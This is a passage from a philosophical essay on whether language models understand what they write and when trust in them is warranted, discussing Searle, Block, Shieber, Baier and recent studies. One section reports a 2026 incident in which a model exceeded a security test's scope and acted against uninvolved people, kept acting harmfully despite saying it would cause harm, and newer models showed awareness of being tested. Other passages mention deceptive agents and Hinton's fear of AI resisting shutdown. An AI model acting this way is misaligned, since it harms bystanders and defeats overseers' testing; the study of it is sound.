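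Hinton went further in a 2023 interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, arguing that a system that predicts the next word can be intelligent, because predicting it really accurately takes intelligence. He described a small puzzle he had given GPT-4. The rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years. The model's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones to fade. A program that merely associated "want white" with "paint white" would have had him repaint the yellow rooms as well.

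### Understanding or shortcuts

The weak point is the phrase "well enough". The formula shows what a perfect predictor would have to match, but real models are far from perfect, and training lowers their loss in any way the data allow.

Suppose a novel has six suspects. A model that gives each a probability of 1/6 has a loss of 2.58 bits on the murderer's name (−log₂ of 1/6). A second model ignores the clues but has learned that the murderer in such books is usually the helpful character nobody suspects. If it therefore gives the right name a probability of 50%, its loss is 1 bit. A third model uses the clues, gives the right name 90%, and has a loss of 0.15 bits. With these invented numbers, the shortcut reduces the loss by 1.58 bits, and using the clues reduces it by only another 0.85. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, 0.85 bits is less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit per token.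 Training to reduce average loss therefore puts very little pressure on a model to learn detection for the sake of that one name.

Sutskever's side has a good answer, which is that the model must predict many words besides the name. Keeping track of who knows what also helps it predict a great many tokens in dialogue, court transcripts, history and gossip. The rule about the helpful character works in one genre but not in police reports. Over trillions of varied tokens, a general skill can improve prediction more than thousands of separate tricks, particularly if the network lacks room for all the tricks.

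So the argument is strongest where text is varied and the shortcuts conflict, and weakest where one shortcut nearly always works. The evidence fits this fairly well. Some models scored highly by looking for the word "not", a shortcut that nothing in their data penalised, and the stock response to "thinks" that Kouwenhoven and colleagues found in OLMo 2 looks similar. These cases make it hard to believe that good prediction guarantees understanding of any particular thing, though it is equally hard to believe that prediction can produce only shortcuts.

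Some critics make the stronger claim that language models only interpolate, filling gaps between examples they have seen. One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) agrees and adds that most of what people do is interpolation too. Another replies that when data have very many dimensions, almost any new input lies outside the range of the old ones, so calling this interpolation explains little. That commenter would rather ask whether models contain systematic representations of the world, and cites studies of model internals, some suggesting that they do and others that they don't.

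Another limit is that writers leave things out. According to another commenter there, law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges, because the models learn from written opinions, which often omit the real grounds of a decision. But the opinions do include the verdicts, and inferring the unwritten grounds from them, as an experienced lawyer does, could help a good enough model make better predictions. However, the written reasons alone may be enough to predict most verdicts.

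A model that predicts text well has learned what people write, which may be false. To continue an essay by someone who believes the earth is flat, the model has to represent his beliefs and reproduce his errors. The prediction argument therefore doesn't show that a model that understands a subject will make true statements about it.

### The 2026 essay in *Nature*

In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) that current language models have general intelligence to the extent that individual people do. They considered the question settled. Their claim is about intelligence, but it bears directly on step 2 because they think people judge one another's understanding by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and that machines should be judged the same way.

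They start from a common informal definition: a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. It needs breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within them. It doesn't need to be perfect, to master everything, or to work the way a brain does. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence:

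- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make either.

The essay credits the best models with the first two tiers. Its evidence is a 2025 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, theorems proved with mathematicians, and scientific hypotheses that later experiments confirmed.

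This record is a fair but limited reply to the charge that models are parrots and so must fail on truly new problems, because olympiad problems are new each year. Chen, Belkin and colleagues also complain that the charge keeps changing. They write that a hypothesis that always predicts failure "just beyond current achievements" is dogma and not science. They answer the objection that models know only words by arguing that language is a compressed record of human knowledge about reality, which models can extract and apply to tasks such as designing experiments.

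Critics also say that general intelligence requires a body. The essay replies that people would ascribe intelligence to an alien who communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for dealing with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Commenters at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* found this weak. Will Conner pointed out that Hawking had a body and acted on his own initiative, and that the serious version of the objection is that an intelligent system must respond to what happens when it acts. Daniel Story noticed that the definition mentions almost all the cognitive tasks that *humans* do, while the reply dismisses tasks involving movement as a human bias. Conner's objection is now somewhat weaker against models that run code, read the error message and try again, although this is much narrower than the feedback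 an animal gets.

### Replies to the essay

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also at Daily Nous, objected to the comparison with people. He argued that a large enough table of stored replies could in principle produce all the right outputs without intelligence, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Ned Block. When someone infers intelligence from another person's conversation, she also relies on knowing that the speaker has a human brain. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not once she learns that somebody is stocking the shelves with clever imitations. Maudlin seems right that behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person, but it is still some evidence, and nobody could build the table.

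In *AI and the human mind*, published in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) makes the related point that nobody fully knows how human minds produce their behaviour, whereas engineers know that language models produce theirs by statistical optimisation of token prediction. That mechanism is enough to explain the models' behaviour, so there is no need to add understanding to the explanation.

The reply "It predicts tokens" describes what training rewarded but leaves open what the network does in order to predict them. If Sutskever and Hinton are right, understanding is part of how the network makes its predictions, so the reply does not rule out understanding. Leon Bergen, a co-author of the essay, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful", which suggests that the explanation is incomplete.

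Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus offer the most useful criticism, with data, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones they have never seen, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason flexibly. They also describe a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input.

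The finding matters a great deal for trust, because a user who checks only whether the ratings agree will miss the difference. But the researchers found that difference by observing behaviour, so the finding does not show that behaviour is the wrong place to look. They asked a better question than whether the answers matched, which Dennett would have called using a probe well.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less convincing when they play down models' results in mathematics. They write that the open problems models had solved were isolated cases, which mainly showed rapid search and recombination of existing techniques. But in May 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. The conjecture was well known, so obscurity cannot explain why nobody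 had settled it. The critics can still say that skill in mathematics does not guarantee good judgment about news sources, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect this kind of unevenness.

### If the machines do understand

If defenders of this view are right and current models understand much of what they write, step 2 is false as stated, but the worry about trust remains. Keller and Eisenmann point out that cognitive abilities vary even among people, and a model could still write as fluently about the subjects it understands poorly as about the rest.

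Hinton, by contrast, thinks the danger comes from systems that do understand and may come to understand more than people do. In the *60 Minutes* interview, he suggested that such systems would be very good at manipulating people because they would have learned from every novel and all of Machiavelli. He has also warned that a system pursuing almost any goal may seek more control as a means to it, and may talk people out of switching it off. Dennett thought such fears distracted from the machines that can't think. Hinton considers it dangerous to believe that the machines can't think, because that belief leads people to underestimate them.

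The two dangers call for different evidence. If the danger is a machine that doesn't understand, large-scale testing can show where it fails. Hinton's machine might pass every test, but users would still need to know whether they could trust it in the stronger sense, which includes good will. A con artist usually understands his victim very well, so understanding is not evidence of good will.

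## The case that trust should not depend on understanding

It is sensible to act on a thermometer's reading, though the thermometer understands nothing, and to ignore a con artist's advice, however much he understands. Some critics conclude that the argument about fluent machines is wrong to base trust on understanding. Someone deciding whether to act on a chatbot's answer should ask how often such answers have been right, what the company behind it stands to gain or lose, and who will be held responsible for a mistake.

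This view is an objection to the assumption behind step 4, that a lack of understanding is what makes trust misplaced. A person can hold it whether or not they accept step 2. Someone who agrees with Bender and Koller that language models understand nothing can still use one for a job it has done well ten thousand times. Hinton, who fears systems that understand a great deal, could refuse to rely on one for that reason.

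### What to look at instead

A nurse who takes a patient's temperature relies on the manufacturer's tests, which compared thermometers of that model with a more accurate instrument. The manufacturer might promise readings accurate to within 0.1 °C between 35 and 42 °C. The tests are good evidence that the thermometer will be accurate for the nurse because they resemble the way she uses it.

Incentives matter most where users can't check the record themselves. A company whose thermometers read two degrees low will lose customers, because anyone can expose the fault with a second thermometer. A chatbot's developer also gains from accuracy, but may have other incentives too. Raters may prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and Kalai and colleagues showed that the usual tests reward a confident guess over "I don't know".

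Someone must also be accountable for errors, and the checks that support this accountability must actually be carried out. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Durán and Pozzi (2025) recall the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualifications. Her patients very likely believed she was competent. They could not test her knowledge of psychiatry, and presumably assumed that an employer or a medical register had done so. Her conversations with patients had not stopped her before a court eventually found her guilty of fraud.

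### Reliance and trust

In everyday English, people trust their cars as well as their friends. Many philosophers follow Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) in using the word more narrowly. For Baier, trust is reliance on another's good will. In her example, people may have to keep buying food at the local shop after someone has poisoned items on its shelves. They may rely on new security guards to deter other customers from doing the same, but they no longer trust those customers.

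The difference shows when something goes wrong. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* notes that much of the later literature ignores the possibility of being let down and treats every breach of trust as a betrayal. That possibility is useful for thinking about software, since a developer whose chatbot gave careless medical advice might have let its users down without betraying them.

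Most philosophers now describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", but they disagree about what that factor is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists competence and willingness among the things a trusting person relies on. A thermometer can be accurate but not willing. Durán and Pozzi think it would also be inappropriate to expect loyalty from a lamp or demand an apology from a car.

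There are several views about what it means to trust an AI system. Some philosophers hold that nobody can trust one in the full sense, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. On another view, people who seem to trust the system really trust its designers. On a third, users give the system discretion, while its designers bear the obligations that come with it. On a fourth, which has no moral element, trusting a system just means relying on it without monitoring it. This is close to the sense of "trust" in step 4.

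Ferrario (2025) found it "somewhat disheartening" that this debate was still going on, but the choice of definition has consequences. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, points out that a definition of trust that applies only to agents also limits people's ability to *distrust* machines, and they may have good reason to want to use that word.

The case against requiring understanding works for what Baier calls reliance, but is much weaker for what she calls trust, which includes an expectation of good will. A user who asks a chatbot for the melting point of tin needs it to be reliable, and whether it understands metals makes no difference if its answers are right. A user who confides in it about her marriage may expect it to look after her interests. Understanding does seem necessary for this kind of trust, because something that can't tell what would hurt a person can't wish her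 well.

One option is to place the trust in people. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, recommends making the social and technical setting around an AI system worthy of trust, not just the system. This requires somebody who can take responsibility for what the system does. Inkeri Koskinen doubts that anyone can take that responsibility in science when the system is opaque, because someone has to be able to explain, on request, how it classifies cases.

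Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that scientists need to trust one another, but thinks they can take appropriate responsibility for opaque systems. He accuses Koskinen of overlooking how opaque people are. A birdwatcher, for example, may identify a distant hawk correctly without being able to say how. Peters seems right about liability, since a manufacturer can pay for damage it can't explain, but compensation doesn't help the next user predict when the fault will come back.

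### Indifference to truth

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers in Glasgow, think the fault is that the models have no attitude to truth. Their 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit" takes its key term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that shows no concern for the truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a student who hasn't done the reading but wants to sound knowledgeable doesn't care whether what they say is true.

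Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish two kinds of bullshit. In *soft* bullshit, the speaker is indifferent to truth but doesn't intend to mislead anyone about what he is up to. *Hard* bullshit includes that intention. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. Any intentions it does have come from its design, and its designers built it to produce humanlike text, which need not be true. They argue more tentatively that it also produces hard bullshit, because its function is to pass for a normal speaker with an agenda of its own, when often it has none.

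A language model produces true and false sentences by the same process. "ChatGPT is bullshit" therefore objects to the word "hallucination", which suggests that a process that normally perceives the world has misfired. For the same reason, the paper argues that errors cast doubt on the correct answers too: "the inaccuracies show that it is bullshitting, even when it's right."

Hicks, Humphries and Slater consider the objection that rocks don't care about truth either, and answer that rocks don't produce text that looks like assertions. But a thermometer is also indifferent to truth, and it does produce readings. Its indifference is harmless because it is built so that its readings depend on the temperature. One should therefore ask what makes a language model's answers depend on the facts.

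Pretraining ties a model's output to what people write, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater concede that this might make a chatbot more accurate than chance. Reasoning training can then reward correct solutions, and tools can give the model sources to draw on. The three philosophers expected little from databases, because they thought the model would only use them to make its text more convincing. But access to genomics databases let GeneGPT score far higher than models without tools, which suggests the philosophers were too pessimistic.

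Sarah Fisher gave a more sympathetic reply in "Large language models and their big bullshit potential" (2024). She agrees that a model can bullshit by answering a factual question without assessing whether the answer is true, but argues that developers can prevent this with suitable guardrails. The charge would then apply to particular systems, much as it does to particular people.

Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tried to measure the fault in "Machine Bullshit" (2025). They compared the probability a model assigned to a statement with whether it went on to assert the statement. Their index is

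1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the two. A model that asserts what it considers probable has an r near 1, and a consistent liar has an r near −1, so both score close to 0. A model whose assertions have nothing to do with its own probabilities scores 1. Liang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the index. That supports Hicks, Humphries and Slater's complaint about products trained to please. It also supports Fisher, because a fault that grows in one stage of training is not simply part of being a language model.

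The index compares a model's assertions with the model's own probabilities, not with the facts, so a sincere model could score well and still be wrong. Someone who needs a correct dose of medicine cares about accuracy as well as sincerity.

### Grasping a situation and acting badly

People who work on AI alignment separate understanding from trust for another reason. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits it has been given. A system could understand a situation very well and still fail by this standard.

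People may not be able to tell which systems are untrustworthy by talking to them. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) argue that the question is now whether people can trust models, since models already pass as human in casual settings. They built a game in which a player questions two AI agents about a fictional incident, knowing that one of them has permission to lie. Over three days of public play in Italian, players identified the deceptive agent in 56.6% of 415 completed sessions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

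A simple rule did much better, at 75.6%, by using the fact that the deceptive agent tended to give shorter, more hedged and less helpful answers. Most players seem to have ignored these differences. But they could ask each agent only a few questions, and a more practised questioner might notice the pattern.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, reported a more troubling case in October 2026. During a computer-security test that July, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. No real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

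Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that its target was a real, uninvolved person. Then they either let it continue the task or asked it directly whether continuing would do harm. With enough evidence, the model usually answered that it would harm a real person. But when it continued the task from the same summary, it carried on with the harmful action. Most other models they tested showed a similar but generally smaller gap between their answers and their actions.

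This is a problem for anyone who would rely on Turing's oral examination. An examiner who asked about the situation would often have heard the right answer but learned little about what the model was going to do. A track record of good answers has the same weakness when the system's job is to act.

It is less clear whether the model fully understood the situation while it was acting. It often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation, and often it did not consider harm at all. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task. If understanding is an ability, one could say that the model had it when questioned but not while working on its task. Or one could say that the model understood throughout but failed to apply what it understood, like a driving instructor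 who knows the danger of texting at the wheel and does it anyway.

The gap also varied with the wording. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in three models and slight or absent in the others they compared. All the experiments involved security tasks, so they don't show how often models behave this way in other work.

A model that carries out long tasks on its own is more like Baier's babysitter than a thermometer, because it has a good deal of discretion to misuse and a thermometer has none. The babysitter decides that the nursery would look nicer in purple and starts painting. Even if her motives are kind, she has taken on more than the parents entrusted to her.

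### Cases the record does not cover

A track record covers only cases that have already come up. It may be enough when a new case resembles them, but otherwise something else has to justify the same confidence, and understanding is the natural candidate. Only one of Chen and colleagues' two programs for falling objects, the one with the equation, gives any reason to expect a good answer for a time that nobody has measured.

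A high test score can hide how often a system will fail in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gets 99% of familiar questions right and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If 2% of the test questions are unfamiliar, it will score 98.2%. If 30% of its users' questions are unfamiliar, it will get only 87.3% of all their questions right. The same system's error rate is then about seven times higher in use than on the test, 12.7% compared with 1.8%.

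The thermometer example also seems less helpful to the critics here. A thermometer understands nothing, but its makers know how it responds to heat, so they can predict that it will work on a patient nobody has measured before and fail in a furnace. Nobody has a comparable theory of a large language model. After Mythos 5 showed biased reasoning in a separate incident, Anthropic searched the model's training for the cause and could not identify a single cause.

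Philosophers disagree about whether it can be right to trust AI systems that nobody can explain. In *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025), Sam Baron defends trusting them, provided there is a sound inductive basis for doing so. Ning Fan replied that their opacity disqualifies them, but Robertson, in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), thinks Baron's case survives the reply. Durán and Pozzi describe a similar approach called computational reliabilism, in which people accept that a system is opaque and look for other signs that it is reliable, such as technical robustness and a good fit with established scientific practice.

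The history of aspirin gives both sides some support. Doctors had prescribed it for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and they had good reason to rely on it. But neither that long record nor Vane's explanation showed them that aspirin can put children with flu or chickenpox at risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness. Researchers found the connection around 1980 by comparing children who developed the syndrome with children who didn't.

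Those who would base trust on a system's track record can reply that a narrow record can be widened. Testers can look for cases unlike those they have already tried. An institution can also restrict a system to the kinds of work that the tests cover, so a hospital might let a model draft letters but not choose doses. In mathematics, proof checkers can verify each result, so the record of the system that produced it hardly matters. Besides, unless a model's internal workings can settle whether it understands chemistry, finding out will also require tests, and these will face the same shortage of unfamiliar cases.

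This is a good reply for institutions with narrow tasks and money for testing. It works less well for a general chatbot, which people use because it accepts almost any question. Restricting use also requires someone to recognise when a case is unfamiliar. A thermometer's range is a pair of numbers, but requests in English have no such scale. Two requests that look alike to a person may differ in a way that affects the model's output, as the single verb did in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' stories.

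Relying on wider testing also means assuming that a system behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. In the Institute's simulations, Anthropic's newer models took unsanctioned actions less often than Mythos 5, but they also showed more awareness that they might be in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations the models did not identify as tests.

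## Could a machine converse perfectly and understand nothing?

Steps 1 and 2 of the argument can both be true only if a machine could converse as well as a person without understanding anything. John Searle and Ned Block each described an imaginary machine to show that this is possible. Searle's machine can run any program, while Block's only looks up replies in a list. Nobody could build Block's list, which matters a good deal for judging real language models but doesn't answer Searle's argument.

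### Searle's room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) responded to some researchers' claim that a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood the short stories it answered questions about. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers can infer that he didn't eat it, and so could Schank's program, because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

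Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room:

1. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing, which to him is just squiggles.
2. They give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first batch by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules that specify which symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions and the rules a program. They call the symbols he hands back answers.

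With practice, the man's answers in Chinese become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and both sets of answers look equally good to someone outside. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so Searle concludes that running the program can't be enough to make a computer understand Chinese either.

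The rules in Searle's Chinese room can be "any formal program you like", including the arithmetic of a neural network. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes the room as a lookup table, but Searle did not limit the rules in that way. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that he framed the argument so that it would not depend on the technology of his day.

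### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the systems reply, the man is one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. He doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it, so that the entire system was inside him. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, and neither would the system, because it is just a part of him.

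That last step is doubtful, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, just as Maui is an island and the United States is not. The man answers correctly when someone asks him in Chinese whether the customer ate the hamburger, but he has no idea what the Chinese story was about when asked in English. One could say that he has two almost unconnected bodies of knowledge in his head.

Searle also considers this version, and replies that the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. But the two sides disagree about whether the Chinese part knows only that, so his answer seems to beg the question, as he accuses his opponents of doing.

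In the robot reply, the computer is inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle thinks anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself in the robot's head, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the legs. He doesn't know this, and he learns nothing about what any symbol means.

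Searle disagrees with Bender and Koller about what the machine is missing. Their octopus has no contact with coconuts, so a model that learned from cameras and a robot's movements as well as from text might overcome their objection, but it would not overcome Searle's.

### Is understanding more like rain or like addition?

Searle thought some machines can understand, because he considered brains to be machines. He thought it was an empirical question whether something made of different material, such as a Martian, could understand too. But he denied that anything understands just because it runs the right program. In his view, anything that understands must have causal powers equal to the brain's, though he did not say in detail what these are. He saw no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulation of a rainstorm to get anyone wet.

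But some simulations do produce the real thing. A program that simulates a clerk adding up a column of figures gets the actual total. Searle groups understanding with rain, lactation and photosynthesis, which simulations don't produce, while someone who thinks understanding consists of abilities would group it with addition. The Chinese room can't settle this dispute, because the two sides will also disagree about whether the system in the room understands.

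Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, weakens the argument's intuitive appeal by comparing language models to brains. At the lowest level, a language model only produces likely sequences of words, but a brain only fires neurons, and almost everyone agrees that this gives rise to meaning. Searle would reply that neurons have the right causal powers. Still, a low-level description of a system can leave out meaning even when the system has it.

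The man in the room also sees very little of what he is doing. Running a language model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If the model had 405 billion parameters and he did one operation a second, he would need about 26,000 years to produce a single token. Searle could correctly say that speed makes no difference to the principle, but people's intuitions about the room come from imagining a man who can follow the rulebook and finish in an afternoon.

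### Block's list of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block wanted to refute the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

The number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large and clever team going through these strings and recording on tape those that read as a conversation in which the second party always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds all the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. The machine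 continues this way for the full hour.

The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it made would be one that a programmer had thought of. He concludes that whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, as well as on the behaviour itself.

Ned Block compares the machine to a man, Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays each grandmaster's moves against the other. Anyone who watches only one board will take him for a genius.

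Block does not think a machine must work the way people do to be intelligent. If Martians talked and behaved like people but processed information quite differently, he would still call them intelligent. He rules out only processing as crude as his machine's. Unlike Searle, he also allows that a program might be enough. He says a machine would have an intelligence of its own if its makers had equipped it with general methods for learning and solving problems.

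*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, without our having to look inside it. One obvious weakness of the machine is that it can't discuss this week's news if its tapes are from last year. Block answers that the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe, who hasn't heard the news either.

### How long the list would have to be

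Block knew that his machine was absurdly large. He supposed that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means.

The number of possible texts matters for a claim about actual language models. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are 20,000^100, or about 10^430, strings of 100 words. Most of these are gibberish, so a fairer count allows for how predictable English is. Its entropy is roughly one bit per character, so each additional character only doubles the number of plausible texts on average. That still leaves 2^1000, or about 10^301, plausible texts of 1,000 characters (about 200 words).

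Block's programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half of the 1,000 characters, the list has to cover about 2^500 possibilities, or 3 × 10^150.

A language model with 405 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, stores about 6.5 × 10^12 bits. Even if each plausible text took up just one bit, a complete list would no longer fit once the texts reached 43 characters (eight or nine words). A million times more storage would add only 20 characters to that limit, so connecting the model to a search engine would make little difference.

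At one bit per character, the model could still memorise up to 6.5 billion passages of 1,000 characters, if it stored nothing else. But it can't have a stored reply for everything a judge might type. *Representation in large language models* compares a list of stored replies to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, which can't give the answer to 13 × 12. A machine that responds correctly to something not on its list must be doing something other than looking up a reply.

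### Shieber's argument from the size of the universe

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) uses the same kind of calculation to defend the Turing test. He grants that Block's machine is logically possible, but asks what a judge can conclude about a machine that has to fit inside the universe.

First, he has to get from the questions a judge asked to those she could have asked. If someone throws darts at random at a board and 75 of 100 land in a red region, the region probably covers more than half of the board. In the same way, suppose a machine replies sensibly to more than 75% of k series of questions, drawn at random from all the possible ones. If it could handle fewer than half of all possible series, the chance of such a good result would be less than

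e^(−k/16).

The chance is about 1 in 500 for 100 series and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. Shieber took the idea from interactive proofs in computer science, where a questioner sets random challenges and the chance of being fooled shrinks with each round.

The second step is to show that the list could not be stored. A list that covered even half of all possible conversations would have to grow exponentially with their length. To find the length at which it could no longer fit in the universe, Shieber estimates how much information the universe can hold. He assumes one bit in every region 10^−35 metres across, about the smallest that physics allows, which gives 10^184 bits, and rounds this up to 10^200. At one bit per character, the list would be too large for conversations longer than about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. If the universe could hold 10^1200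 bits, the limit would still be only about 4,000 characters, or 800 words.

Block suggested that his tapes might fit inside a head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber replies that, according to current physics, a region can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter divides. This limit lowers his estimate of how much information the universe can hold to about 10^120 bits.

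His argument also requires that the judge may ask about anything and that the machine has no outside help. A six-line program could pass two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, the same trick Jones used at chess. A pass is evidence only for the judge who asked the questions, because someone who reads the transcript afterwards can't tell whether she chose them to suit the machine.

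The assumption of random sampling is the hardest to satisfy, because real judges don't draw questions at random from everything that could be said. Many ask where the other party lives or what the weather is like. A machine with stored replies to popular questions and some evasions for the rest might do well with such judges, even if it could handle only a tiny share of all possible questions. Block proposed a machine of this kind, combining a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's.

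A similar problem arises in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI models by how well they imitate one another. Nobody can test an imitation in every possible context, so one of the models chooses the questions, and the result depends on which model that is. Shieber's conclusion likewise holds only for judges who ask unusual enough questions, and nobody can use his formula to check whether a particular judge did.

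### What the size argument leaves open

A machine that can't store its replies has to generalise, which means replying suitably to remarks it has no stored answer for. Generalising alone is a modest achievement, since ELIZA's rule for "I am" works on any number of sentences that Weizenbaum never thought of. But ELIZA's replies soon stop making sense if the user tests it, so it fails Shieber's other condition.

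A program that met both conditions would have to be far more sophisticated than ELIZA, but the calculation doesn't show how it would work or how much it would have to represent about the world. Dennett, in his quick-probe assumption, assumes it would have to represent a great deal. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reviews the evidence on actual models and concludes, with some qualifications, that they are more than approximate lookup tables.

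To conclude that a machine that generalises is intelligent, Shieber must also assume that anything able to converse sensibly without such vast storage is intelligent. He doesn't claim to have proved this, only to have removed Block's objection to it. Searle would reject the assumption, since a compact program that generalises is still a program, and he could follow its rules without understanding Chinese. Shieber calls Searle's starting point "an article of faith that is too woolly to argue against", which may be fair but doesn't refute it.

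### Logical possibility and machines that people can build

Block's machine is logically possible, so intelligence cannot be defined as the ability to converse well. But we can infer very little from this about machines that people can build. To handle long and inventive questioning on any subject, such a machine would have to work out most of its replies. That would require using a great many concepts correctly in unfamiliar cases, which is functional understanding. So it is very unlikely that anyone will build a machine that converses perfectly without functional understanding. A machine with functional understanding could still lack human-like understanding, and if Searle is right, no conversation could reveal whether it did.

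Searle's argument may show that a machine can converse perfectly without understanding, but it gives anyone warning about trust no reason to expect the surprising failures that step 4 depends on. The room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so a person who relied on them would do no worse, although she would be mistaken if she thought the room cared about her. Bender and Koller's octopus fails A when the bear attacks, but Searle's room would give her advice as good as a person's.

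## How hard is it to catch out a language model in conversation?

Shieber's defence of the Turing test relies on judges who ask unusual questions. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the software engineer Kevin Lacker put such questions to GPT-3. He knew it was a machine and wanted to find out what it couldn't do. In later experiments, volunteers had to work out which of two strangers was the machine. Finding a model's errors was easy in 2020 and takes more effort now. It has also become very hard for ordinary people to tell a model from a person in short chats, though some software still can.

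### Nonsense questions

Lacker started each session with a prompt OpenAI suggested, which gave five factual questions and their correct answers so that GPT-3 would continue the pattern. The model did well on ordinary questions, such as how many legs a frog has or who was president of the United States in 1801. It did slightly worse on comparisons that people rarely write down. When asked which of two objects was heavier, it got four out of five pairs right, but answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster.

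Lacker then asked GPT-3 questions that no normal person would ask. It answered that the sun has one eye, that "A blade of grass has one eye," and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When he asked who was president of the United States in 1600, it named Queen Elizabeth I. Lacker advised Turing test judges to include some nonsense questions and see whether the replies were what a person would say.

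Nick Cammarata of OpenAI thought GPT-3 answered nonsense questions because of the prompt. Every question in the prompt had a straightforward answer, so the most likely continuation was another one. He added an introduction describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 then began to reject questions like Lacker's.

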